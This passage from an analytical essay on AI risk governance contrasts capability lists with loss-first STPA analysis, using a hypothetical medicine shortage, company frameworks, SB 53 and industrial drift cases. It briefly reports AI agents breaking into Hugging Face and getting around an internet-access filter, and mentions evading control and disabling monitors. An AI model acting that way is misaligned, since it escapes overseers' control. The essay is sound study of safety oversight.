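A manufacturer announces that a factory producing a tenth of the supply will close for four weeks. The country will lose 30,000 doses a week, or 120,000 in total, which the wholesalers can easily cover. But every assistant reads the announcement within minutes and orders an extra four weeks' supply, as a careful buyer might. The extra orders come to 3,000 × 400 = 1.2 million doses, twice what the wholesalers have. Half of the hospitals get their full orders. The others wait for new production, and within days some of their patients go without the medicine.

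No list entry clearly covers this case. The assistants did not help anyone make a weapon, break into computers, manipulate people or speed up AI research. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems concerns AI that might work against the people who rely on it, but these assistants did what their hospitals wanted. An extra order from a single hospital would have done no harm.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sets out the 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, or behavioural tendencies, that the EU code of practice names. The nearest entry to this example is the propensity for mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models. But a tester with one copy of the assistant would see a sensible order. To discover the shortage under this heading, the tester would need thousands of copies, a simulation of the medicine market, and the idea of announcing a factory closure.

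Public tests rarely cover such things. Prandi and colleagues used an AI model to classify 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks. On average, 61.6 per cent of the questions relevant to the code concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. The other 20 entries together accounted for about 7 per cent. Most of these benchmarks measure general knowledge and reasoning, and developers run separate tests for dangerous capabilities, so the figures do not cover everything developers test.

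Hammond and colleagues describe the general problem behind the hospital case, which is that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to significant harm globally. They expect many future agents to run on a small number of similar models, which would give them the same weaknesses. A real precedent is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues note that programs with similar strategies may all buy or sell at once in such cases because they react to the same signal.

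They also ran a small experiment on how errors accumulate between AI systems. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and, after each rewrite, answered ten factual questions about the original article. Its accuracy fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. On average, each step lost roughly 6 per cent of the remaining accuracy, so somebody who checked a single rewrite might well have accepted it.

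The flash crash also weakens the hospital case as an argument about general capability, because trading programs are narrow, and simple reordering software could empty a warehouse in the same way. The hospital case mainly shows that testers who examine one unit can miss harm that arises among thousands. General capability makes this problem harder to correct, because the wholesalers and manufacturers may also use the same model, and its developer cannot study every market in which customers will use it.

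### Losing influence to capable workers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a much larger harm that would not need a sudden jump in ability or a conspiracy among AI systems. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work and so cannot neglect people entirely. In the US, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent.

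If AI systems did most work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence would weaken. People would earn less and so have less power as consumers. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to companies that did not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make it harder for people to use either to protect their place in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly to extinction.

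The ability that matters most here is competence at ordinary work, which is what customers pay for. People's loss of influence could still be listed under "loss of control", where Bengio and colleagues discuss it, but a test of one model could not measure how much influence people had already lost. According to Kulveit and colleagues, most work on existential risk from AI, including frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities, addresses deliberate misuse and sudden takeover instead. This would help explain why the lists fit those scenarios better.

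Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual disempowerment is unlikely to unfold as Kulveit and colleagues describe. He objects that they include only feedback that worsens the decline, and leave out political movements, social conflict and other resistance that could slow or reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate that people might notice and resist, but expect economic pressure to undermine the political and cultural means of doing so. There is little evidence to settle the dispute, because nobody has observed an economy that does not need human labour.

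Jedlička's objection still leaves capability lists incomplete. He expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause major social disruption even before such AI exists. That would be another route to harm that testers could not find by measuring a model's abilities.

### Few ways to cause mass harm

Defenders of short lists can accept that a general system's tasks and contexts are unlimited and that any list is finite, but deny that the routes to severe harm are too varied for a short list. There are only so many ways to kill tens of thousands of people, such as releasing a pathogen or a poison, using nuclear weapons, disabling essential infrastructure or starting a war. Suppose that a million plots, involving terrorists, governments or AI systems acting on their own, could lead to an artificial epidemic. They would all require a pathogen, so a single entry for biological weapons could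 cover them all, including those that nobody has imagined.

This reply also reduces the worry about combinations of abilities and about planning systems. A system may find a new plan for causing an epidemic, but it will still need a pathogen, so testing whether it can obtain or make one could give warning. People can also guard these bottlenecks without testing any model. Bengio and colleagues recommend screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker regardless of how many models helped write the order.

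The reply is strongest for deliberate mass killing by people with few resources. Such people usually lack specialised knowledge, and a model that supplies it could greatly increase the harm they can do. The entries for biological and chemical weapons address this danger.

Testing for capabilities works less well when AI systems already control something important. An outsider has to break into an electricity grid's computers to cut the power, but a system that runs the grid could do it with the abilities it uses every day. A test of hacking skill would not reveal this danger, because the system already has access. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems partly allows for this, since it takes access into account.

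A short list of means can also require a long list of abilities. A person might get a pathogen by making it, by deceiving laboratory staff or by forging the paperwork for a shipment. Developers who tested only for skill in biology would miss deception and forgery. People draw up the list of means from what they know at the time, so a 1930 list of ways to destroy a city would probably have omitted the atomic bomb.

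The reply fails for gradual disempowerment, which has no single means that a developer could test for. The hospital case is a weaker counterexample, because a shortage of one medicine would probably kill far fewer people than the events Shevlane and colleagues had in mind, and officials could ration the remaining doses. A short list might therefore miss many serious harms and still cover most of the risk of the worst ones. Nobody can say how much of that risk it covers without estimating how likely the routes it leaves out are.

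### Broad entries such as autonomy

Developers could also try to cover the remaining routes with broader entries. Bengio and colleagues include "unconstrained autonomy" among the capabilities to assess, and the EU code lists autonomy, long-horizon planning and tool use. A planning system that found an unlisted route to harm would probably need these abilities to follow it, so a high score would be a reason for caution even if nobody knew the route. The EU's AI Act uses an even broader sign, the amount of computation used to train a model.

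Broad entries do not distinguish well between dangerous and harmless systems. The EU code also lists the ability to process several types of data, such as text and images, and many current models can do this. An entry that nearly every new model meets cannot help a developer decide which models to hold back.

Broad entries also give less guidance about safeguards. If a model knows how to make a pathogen, its developer can block conversations on that subject. But when the concern is a model's high autonomy, the developer has to limit what it may do in general, even though customers want agents that work independently.

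An entry for autonomy would not have prevented the hospital shortage either. Suppose a human buyer had to approve every order. The buyer would see the factory announcement, the hospital's supply of only a few days and its request for 400 extra doses, and would probably approve the order. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human review can fail when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. This buyer could have enough time and authority, and excellent evidence about one hospital, but still know nothing about the other 2,999 orders.

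## What changes if the analysis of AI starts from unacceptable losses?

The purchasing assistants caused a medicine shortage without using any ability that developers usually test for. An analyst who started from the shortage rather than the model would have been more likely to anticipate it.

In a capability-first analysis, the analyst asks what a model can do and then how that could harm people. In a loss-first analysis, the analyst starts with losses and follows the steps of STPA to hazards, constraints and controllers, applying them to the model and everything around it. Finally, the analyst identifies why the controllers might not enforce the constraints. The reasons include the model's abilities, late information, bad incentives and broken equipment.

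### Why start from losses

There are fewer losses than ways of causing them. Patients could go without a medicine because of a factory fire, a contaminated batch, a strike, an attack on a wholesaler's computers or 3,000 cautious orders. Losses also change more slowly than technology. Hospitals wanted to avoid running out of medicine long before they had software. Meta (2025) built its first safety framework around outcomes partly because it expected capabilities to evolve, whereas "the outcomes we want to prevent tend to be more enduring".

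Starting from losses also makes it easier to see what each safeguard protects. Leveson and Thomas claim that engineers using STPA can easily trace every part of a design back to the requirements behind it. If a manager later wants to remove a limit on orders because it reduces sales, they can look up which constraint the limit enforces and which loss that constraint prevents. Capability lists also make some of these links. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, puts a risk of severe harm and a set of safeguards next to each capability threshold. But OpenAI can operate most of those safeguards itself, and a wholesaler's rule about orders would be hard to fit in.

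### The hospital case, from the loss downwards

The analyst starts with one loss:

- L1: Patients die or become seriously ill because they do not get a medicine they need.

Two hazards could lead to it:

- H1: A hospital has less of the medicine than its patients will need before the next delivery (L1).
- H2: The wholesalers have too little left to meet the hospitals' normal orders until the factory reopens (L1).

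The constraint for H1 is that every hospital must have enough medicine to last until its next delivery. The constraint for H2 is that the wholesalers must hold back enough for normal orders. The closure will cost the country 120,000 doses, so the wholesalers must keep at least that many of their 600,000. They can spare the other 480,000, or 160 per hospital, for hospitals that want a bigger reserve, but the assistants ordered 400 each.

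Next, the analyst lists the controllers:

| Controller | Commands | Information it needs | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing assistant | Order medicine | The hospital's needs, other hospitals' orders, the wholesalers' stock | The hospital's own stock, public announcements |
| Hospital buyer | Approve orders, set the assistant's rules | The same | The same |
| Wholesaler | Fill, reduce or delay orders | How much each hospital really needs | Its own stock and the orders it receives |
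| Health ministry | Ration the medicine, grant exceptions | National stock and total orders | Reports from hospitals that have run short |
| AI developer | Change how the assistants respond to announcements | How thousands of copies behave together | Tests of single copies, customer complaints |

None of these controllers receives the total of the extra orders before the medicine leaves the warehouses. A wholesaler can add up its own orders, but cannot tell which hospitals are short and which are ordering extra as a precaution. The ministry finds out only after hospitals have run short.

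A sensible assistant gives an unsafe command because it lacks the total. In its process model, its own order makes no difference to the national supply. This is nearly true for one hospital, since 400 doses are about 0.07 per cent of the wholesalers' stock, but 3,000 hospitals each ordering 400 doses would need twice that stock.

The analyst can now write down some unsafe control actions. An assistant orders 400 extra doses while the other assistants do the same (H2). A wholesaler fills every order in full, first come first served, when the orders total more than it can spare (H1, H2). The ministry does not ration the medicine until hospitals report shortages (H1).

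Supplying the missing feedback would not be enough, because the assistants might order even sooner if they could see the wholesalers' stock falling. It would be safer for the wholesalers to limit extra orders as soon as a factory announces a closure. A limit of 160 doses per hospital would leave no margin for error. A limit of 100 would use 300,000 doses and leave the wholesalers with 180,000 after the closure. The wholesalers would also have to share their records, or a hospital could order 100 doses from each of them. A hospital with a sudden outbreak might need more than the limit, so somebody at the ministry must be able to grant an exception quickly.

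At this point the analyst considers the model's abilities. The assistants all read the announcement within minutes and drew the same conclusion. Human buyers might have panicked too, but probably over several days and to different degrees, which would have given the wholesalers time to react. The analyst should also consider abilities that appear on lists of AI risks, such as hacking. An attacker could use a model with strong hacking skills to shut down a wholesaler's ordering system, which would also leave hospitals short.

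### The same case, from capabilities upwards

| | Capability-first | Loss-first |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model have a dangerous ability? | How could patients go without the medicine? |
| What the analyst examines | One copy of the model | Hospitals, wholesalers, ministry, developer and assistants |
| Finding | No threshold crossed | Nobody sees the total of the extra orders |
| Who has to act | Nobody | Mainly the wholesalers and the ministry |
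| Remedy | None | A limit on extra orders, with exceptions |
| Effort | One set of tests for all customers | A separate analysis for each market |

The comparison is unfair to capability tests because the invented case places the danger outside the model. An analyst who already knows how the shortage happens can also easily choose hazards that fit it. The developer can test its model before release without asking anyone, but it does not know how much medicine the wholesalers hold (last row). A loss-first analysis of this case needs the cooperation of organisations that may not know they depend on the same model.

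### Rules that begin with outcomes

Several rules for AI developers already begin with outcomes. One is *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), which applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the EU. Meta replaced its 2025 framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

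| | Outcome | Where it returns to named abilities or conduct |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | Help with weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes; evading control |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities |
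| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or loss from a single incident | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control |
| Meta, 2025 | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm, with no figure | "Enabling capabilities" for cyber, chemical and biological scenarios |
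| Meta, 2026 | The same, with no figure | The same, plus capabilities that could lead to loss of control |

California's definition covers an incident only if the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The hospital shortage would not qualify even if 1,000 patients died, because ordering medicine is none of these things.

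According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft's definition of catastrophic risk set the figure at 100 people and covered any "incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability". Legislators halved the number, removed that phrase, and restricted the definition to single incidents, which makes it harder to apply to harm that builds up from thousands of separate actions. Although the definition no longer mentions dangerous capabilities, the final law still requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise on whether to update three definitions that concern which models and developers the law covers. This requirement does not include the definition of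 catastrophic risk.

The dollar threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at least a hundred times higher than the one in its Frontier Governance Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework's definition is close to California's but leaves out serious injuries, which California counts along with deaths.

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first chooses areas of capability and then looks for routes to severe harm within each one. The company was still rating models by capability in November 2026, despite the rewrite that Constantin had reported. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes the release of a model that finds and exploits security flaws. Most of the risks named in the Frontier Governance Framework have three tiers, which describe what a model can do. Manipulation is an exception. OpenAI believes monitoring after release may deal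 with it better than testing before release, which fits the view that this risk depends heavily on how people use a model.

Meta has gone furthest towards starting from outcomes. In its 2025 framework, it worked back from outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons to scenarios and the abilities they would require. Meta reasoned that each scenario described an essential part of the route to the outcome, so a model that could not enable the scenario could not be used to cause the outcome. This is correct only if every route to the outcome includes that part.

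The 2026 framework adds loss of control, and Meta's approach to this risk is close to STPA. Meta started from two abilities it needs to keep control, evaluating models before release and monitoring them in operation. In STPA's terms, losing either ability is a hazard. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, but it decided against listing the possible catastrophes because many of them may not be foreseeable.

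Even so, Meta ends with a column of model capabilities, such as recognising a test or disabling a monitor. In one scenario, new abilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them, and Meta lists the ability to do AI research independently beside it. But a company could also fall behind because it cut its testing staff or brought a launch forward, which no test of a model would reveal.

Meta's revisions are a small test of whether outcomes are more stable than capabilities. Within 14 months, Meta had added a new area, loss of control of AI, and rewritten its first cyber outcome. It replaced the 2025 version, the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, with a cheaper or easier cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The 2025 version described something an AI system would do, so the part that changed was closer to a mechanism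 than to a loss. The new area is harder to reconcile with the idea that outcomes are stable, because the risk of losing control of AI was already well known in 2025.

### A list of losses is still a list

People can omit a loss from a list as easily as they can omit an ability. SB 53 covers deaths, injuries and property damage, so it does not cover the permanent loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Meta would also find this loss hard to include, because Meta requires a scenario that testers can simulate. The company acknowledges that some catastrophes unfold gradually and leaves these to its other processes.

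Defenders of the loss-first approach can reply that such gaps are easier to find than gaps in a list of a general model's abilities, which nobody can check just by reading it. Anyone can read a page of losses and notice that something they care about is missing, even if they know nothing about AI.

The reply is weaker for the later steps of the analysis. The hospital case has one loss, two hazards and five controllers, but it could easily have dozens of scenarios, and an analyst may miss some of them. The loss is still recorded, though, so the next analyst can start from it again.

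### Whose losses count?

An analyst who lists the losses that stakeholders find unacceptable still has to decide who the stakeholders are. In the hospital case, the ministry's analysis treats the order for an extra 400 doses as an unsafe control action. If one hospital did the analysis for itself, the loss would be its own patients going without medicine, and the same order would be a safeguard because it would help to prevent that.

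How large a loss must be to count is also a value judgement. Under California's definition, an incident that kills 51 people counts, but 1,000 incidents that kill 10 people each do not.

Capability lists depend on similar judgements, though these are harder to see. A company that tracks biological weapons but not manipulation has also decided which harms deserve most attention. Koessler and colleagues identify three judgements behind any limit on acceptable risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should matter, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits. They also cite US oil and gas facilities, which must meet stricter limits for vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

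Outsiders can dispute specific losses once they are written down, but that does not give them a role in choosing which losses are listed. If a developer drew up the list alone, patients would probably have no say in it.

### When to stop a release

An instruction to prevent mass deaths is little help to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Other industries turn such instructions into numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, they consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to apply.

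Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, show one way to get from an unacceptable loss to limits on a system's capabilities. A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular way. In their example, the developer must show that the system has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No test could measure this directly, so they break the claim down into capability "red lines" that the system must not cross.

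Their example therefore returns to capabilities, as the laws and company frameworks do. Unlike them, it requires the developer to explain why staying below the red lines keeps the risk acceptable, and reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the explanation convinces them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

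A loss-first analysis sometimes produces a clear limit of its own. The wholesalers can spare 480,000 doses and each assistant orders 400 extra, so they can cover the extra orders from 480,000 / 400 = 1,200 hospitals without breaking the constraint. Until the wholesalers limit orders, no more than 1,200 hospitals should use assistants that behave this way. Nobody could get this number by testing the model alone. But the developer would need to know the wholesalers' stock, and similar assistants sold by its competitors would have to count toward the limit.

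### Causes that nobody imagined

An analyst can name a loss and still fail to imagine what will cause it. A team asking how hospitals could run out of medicine might think of fires, strikes and cyberattacks but not of thousands of identical purchasing assistants. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA can reveal "unknown unknowns" early in development. Meta, by contrast, writes that it "cannot claim to have anticipated all potential threat scenarios". The trial by Sulaman and colleagues supports Meta's caution, since their STPA did not identify several serious hazards that had been found in the FMEA.

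Sometimes people can enforce a constraint without knowing what threatens it. If the wholesalers always keep 120,000 doses for normal orders during the closure, they protect patients from a rush of orders whether it comes from AI assistants, a rumour or a faulty spreadsheet. This works because the wholesalers can count their stock and refuse an order before the medicine leaves the warehouse.

A new pathogen may already have spread by the time doctors notice it, so people have to work out in advance the routes by which it could be released. They can then test whether AI models have the abilities those routes require, which is one of the few ways to get an early warning.

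## Why do fixed lists of AI risks go out of date?

Lists of AI risks go out of date because models gain new abilities, the safeguards behind the lists weaken in daily use, and companies rewrite the lists themselves. A developer's tests for the abilities that a pathogen attack would require are useful only while its list of those abilities remains correct. More frequent testing helps with new abilities, but it doesn't reveal that a safeguard has stopped working, and a list that a company has just weakened can look up to date.

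### New abilities

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes the control of dangerous industries as a series of levels, from legislators and regulators down through managers and staff to the physical process. The levels change at different speeds, with technology fastest, management slower and law slowest. US regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules.

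Partly for this reason, governments came to rely more on a general duty for employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. Such a duty doesn't go out of date when somebody invents a new machine. But it leaves companies to decide what it requires, and Rasmussen reports public concern that it was too loose to enforce. Governments therefore typically made companies document how they were complying and disclose those documents. Similarly, California's SB 53 lets AI developers set their own capability thresholds but requires them to publish how they do it.

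An AI company can revise its list of risks much faster than a regulator can write a rule. Meta, for example, added loss of control to its framework within 14 months. But a company can revise its list quickly only if somebody notices that AI has a new ability, and Stelling and colleagues found no company with a process for discovering unknown risks.

### How controls erode

Rasmussen also explained how an organisation can become unsafe without anyone deciding to take more risk. He pictured everyday work as moving around in a space with three boundaries:

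- Past the boundary of economic failure, the organisation cannot afford to continue.
- Past the boundary of unacceptable workload, the staff cannot keep up.
- Past the boundary of acceptable performance, the work is no longer safe.

Managers demand efficiency to avoid economic failure, and staff look for easier methods to avoid overload. Together these pressures move the work towards the boundary of acceptable performance. People also constantly vary how they work as conditions change, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. This variation gives them many chances to find cheaper and easier methods, so the work gradually shifts in a consistent direction, a process Rasmussen called migration. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while they continue.

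Staff notice costs and tiredness every day, but they may not notice that they are approaching the limit of safe work, especially if the system has several layers of defence. Suppose a chemical plant has ten dangerous errors a year and three independent checks, each of which catches 90 per cent of the errors that reach it. One error in 1,000 gets past all three, so the plant can expect one accident a century. If one check lapses, the plant can expect an accident every ten years. It will probably still run for years without an accident, and the managers may conclude that the check was unnecessary. If a second check lapses, the plant can expect an accident every year.

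The people responsible for each check may also assume that the other checks still work. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Different people had decided on the ship's design, the berths, the cargo, passenger numbers, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. Each was trying to be cost-effective, and none could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen thought that preventing the final mistake in such cases would probably only delay the accident until something else triggered it.

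The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why people involved in a risky project don't see the danger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises her account of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. For years, engineers had documented erosion of the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets, and they took each safe return as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers warned that the O-rings could fail in the cold. Originally, NASA had to establish that a launch was safe, but by then those who wanted a delay had to prove that it was unsafe.

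Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People repeatedly break a safety norm without disaster and come to regard the practice as normal. They need not be reckless or dishonest, and in Vaughan's account the managers believed the launch was safe. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, uses the term "drift into failure" for a whole organisation's gradual movement towards the edge of safe operation, as each small compromise makes the next easier to justify.

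### When the work quadruples

A control can also erode because the work around it grows. Suppose an AI company's reviewers can check 100 software changes a day. Its engineers make 100 changes a day, so the reviewers check all of them. Then the engineers start using AI agents to write code and make 400 changes a day. The reviewers still check 100, so coverage falls to 25 per cent, although nobody has changed a rule and the reviewers work as hard as before.

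Suppose also that one change in 10,000 accidentally disables a safeguard, and that reviewers catch every such change they check. Before the increase, none got through. Now 300 changes a day go unchecked, so the company can expect to lose a safeguard about every 33 days.

If managers require reviewers to check every change, the problem becomes harder to see. Ten reviewers working eight hours each have 4,800 minutes in total, or 48 minutes per change for 100 changes and 12 minutes for 400. The company could truthfully report that every change was reviewed, even if 12 minutes is too short to find the serious errors.

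### The Boeing 737 MAX

For example, an assessment of the 737 MAX became outdated while the aircraft was still in development. Reuters reports that two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. Boeing had defended this subsystem by pointing to its success in a military tanker.

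The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, examined how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the Boeing 737 MAX. According to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing designed the MCAS software for tight turns at high speed and then modified it for situations in which the nose tended to rise at low speed, changing it from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

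Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing assessed each change to the program and judged it acceptable. But the panel, as quoted by Reuters, found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". The FAA's procedure for modified aircraft had a similar gap. Regulators examined the changed parts and the areas they affected, which worked well for separate changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects. Some of the design rules that applied to the MAX dated from 1967, when the FAA certified the original 737.

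The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that information about the change had not reached the right people. According to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), Boeing did not submit certification documents about modifications that greatly increased the power of MCAS to lower the nose. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. The FAA also relied on Boeing to identify significant changes. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, so the agency did not focus on it, The Columbian reports.

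The FAA's reviewers also had too many changes to review. The panel found that too few FAA specialists worked on the new design and that they knew too little about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). The journalist Christine Negroni describes the inspector general's charts of how the work was divided, and reports in *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max* that Boeing's share of the approval of its own certification plans rose from about a third to nearly 90 per cent in three years.

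After the crashes, the FAA appointed a board of independent experts to evaluate the redesigned software (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). Boeing told AIN (2020) that MCAS could no longer activate repeatedly or on a signal from a single sensor. But the pressure on the regulators continued. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

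The MAX only partly fits the idea of drift. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the FAA and Boeing followed established processes, and the program became dangerous through a series of changes. But Negroni's title accuses Boeing of deception. If a company deliberately withholds documents, making its staff more aware of drift will not solve the problem, and regulators need the power to obtain the documents themselves.

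### When companies rewrite the list

Operators at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, were supposed to keep methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid, refrigerated. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) describes how somebody switched the refrigeration off, probably to save money. The liquid became warmer, and staff raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, which removed the chance of an early warning. In 1984 the plant released the chemical, in one of the worst industrial accidents in history.

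An AI company that changes a threshold or removes a risk from its list may have good reasons. But afterwards, anyone who checks the company's conduct against its current policy will find that it complies. To see what has changed, they have to compare the versions:

| | Before | After | Related changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion was a tracked category | OpenAI no longer tracks it | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
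| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic would pause if its protections were not ready | It would not pause without a significant lead over competitors | Anthropic publishes Risk Reports and safety roadmaps |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | The 2025 framework applied | OpenAI was rewriting it | Stronger monitoring of its models |

OpenAI said it would still address the risk of persuasion through its usage policies, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. But removing the category also removed the threshold at which OpenAI had promised stronger safeguards. To use its competitor clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce any adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

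Semafor reported Anthropic's change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that pauses alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead, which is a serious argument against an unconditional promise to pause. But the new condition makes the promise weakest when competition is closest, which is probably when the pressure to cut corners is strongest.

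OpenAI began its 2026 framework revision after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, according to Constantin. The fact that OpenAI responded to an incident does not show whether the new framework is stricter or looser than the old one.

### Are AI developers drifting?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers face the same conditions as the organisations behind Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They identify four mechanisms:

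- Production pressure makes safety work seem like an obstacle. The leading developers compete with one another, and the United States competes with China.
- Past success gives false assurance. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, developers take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are good.
- Structural secrecy keeps information from the people who need it, simply because organisations divide up work. At the FAA, the flight-test staff knew what the certification engineers did not. At an AI company, safety researchers may find a problem that never affects the decision to release a model.
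- Independent oversight weakens. Developers write their own safety frameworks, conduct most of the tests and decide whether they have passed, much as Boeing did much of the FAA's certification work.

On this view, a company can complete every safety process and still drift, because the drift happens through those processes. Barkett and colleagues support this with the public resignations of safety researchers, some of whom wrote that their employers had put products before safety. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every industry it covered, including oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail.

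The evidence for the mechanisms of drift is stronger than the evidence that AI companies are drifting now. Barkett and colleagues call their contribution mainly conceptual and admit that they have no "smoking gun". People who resign over safety are also more likely to describe a problem than those who stay. Unlike NASA and Boeing, AI companies employ researchers who study and publish on how AI systems and their oversight could fail, which could help the companies avoid drifting.

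### Drift or learning?

Drift is easy to see after a disaster, when investigators know which compromises mattered. Rasmussen pointed out that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why strikers can disrupt an organisation by following them exactly. So an investigator can find a broken rule after almost any accident. Many organisations that never had an accident probably made similar compromises, but nobody documented them in detail. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them well, and they acknowledge that the cases don't show how often drift ends in failure.

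Changing a framework can also be a sign of learning. A company that kept its 2023 list unchanged would ignore what researchers have learned since. Some of the original tests were poor, and some thresholds were too vague to apply. Even a looser rule can be an improvement if the old one took staff time away from a greater danger.

AI developers also paused some of their work in August and September 2026, which suggests that production pressure doesn't always override other concerns. OpenAI's "Path to Astra" describes a two-week pause in training its latest models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

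On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a filter that restricted its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

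These pauses cause delays in a competitive market, so they are better evidence of commitment than a published promise. But OpenAI's pauses came after incidents had made the danger visible, whereas migration happens while nothing seems to be wrong. NASA also stopped flying shuttles after it lost Challenger. Financial and time pressures remained after flights resumed, and NASA lost Columbia in 2003 after what Leveson describes as migration under those pressures. A better test of the AI companies will be whether the controls they added in 2026 still work after a year or two without a serious incident.

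Barkett and colleagues propose another test, based on the revision histories of safety frameworks. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new safety information and clarify or strengthen their thresholds. If they are normalising deviance, their revisions should follow competitive events, make the language more permissive, and further entrench clauses about competitors.

The three revisions in the table show signs of both drift and learning. OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's 2026 condition both refer to competitors, as the theory of drift predicts. Anthropic's Risk Reports give outsiders more information, which fits learning better. The timing of OpenAI's latest revision, which followed an incident, also fits learning. But three revisions by two companies are far too few to determine which explanation is better.

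Timing alone could also mislead researchers, because if competitors release an important model every four weeks, every revision will come within two weeks of a release, whatever the reason for the revision. Researchers would need to compare revision dates with dates chosen at random, and have people who don't know the dates judge whether each revision is stricter or looser.

Internal records would be more informative. If a company raised a threshold a month after its tests showed that the next model would cross it, with no new evidence that the old threshold was too low, the change would resemble what happened with the alarm at Bhopal. If the company had instead written down a year earlier what evidence would justify a change, and that evidence had since appeared, the revision would look much more like learning.

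### Watching the assumptions

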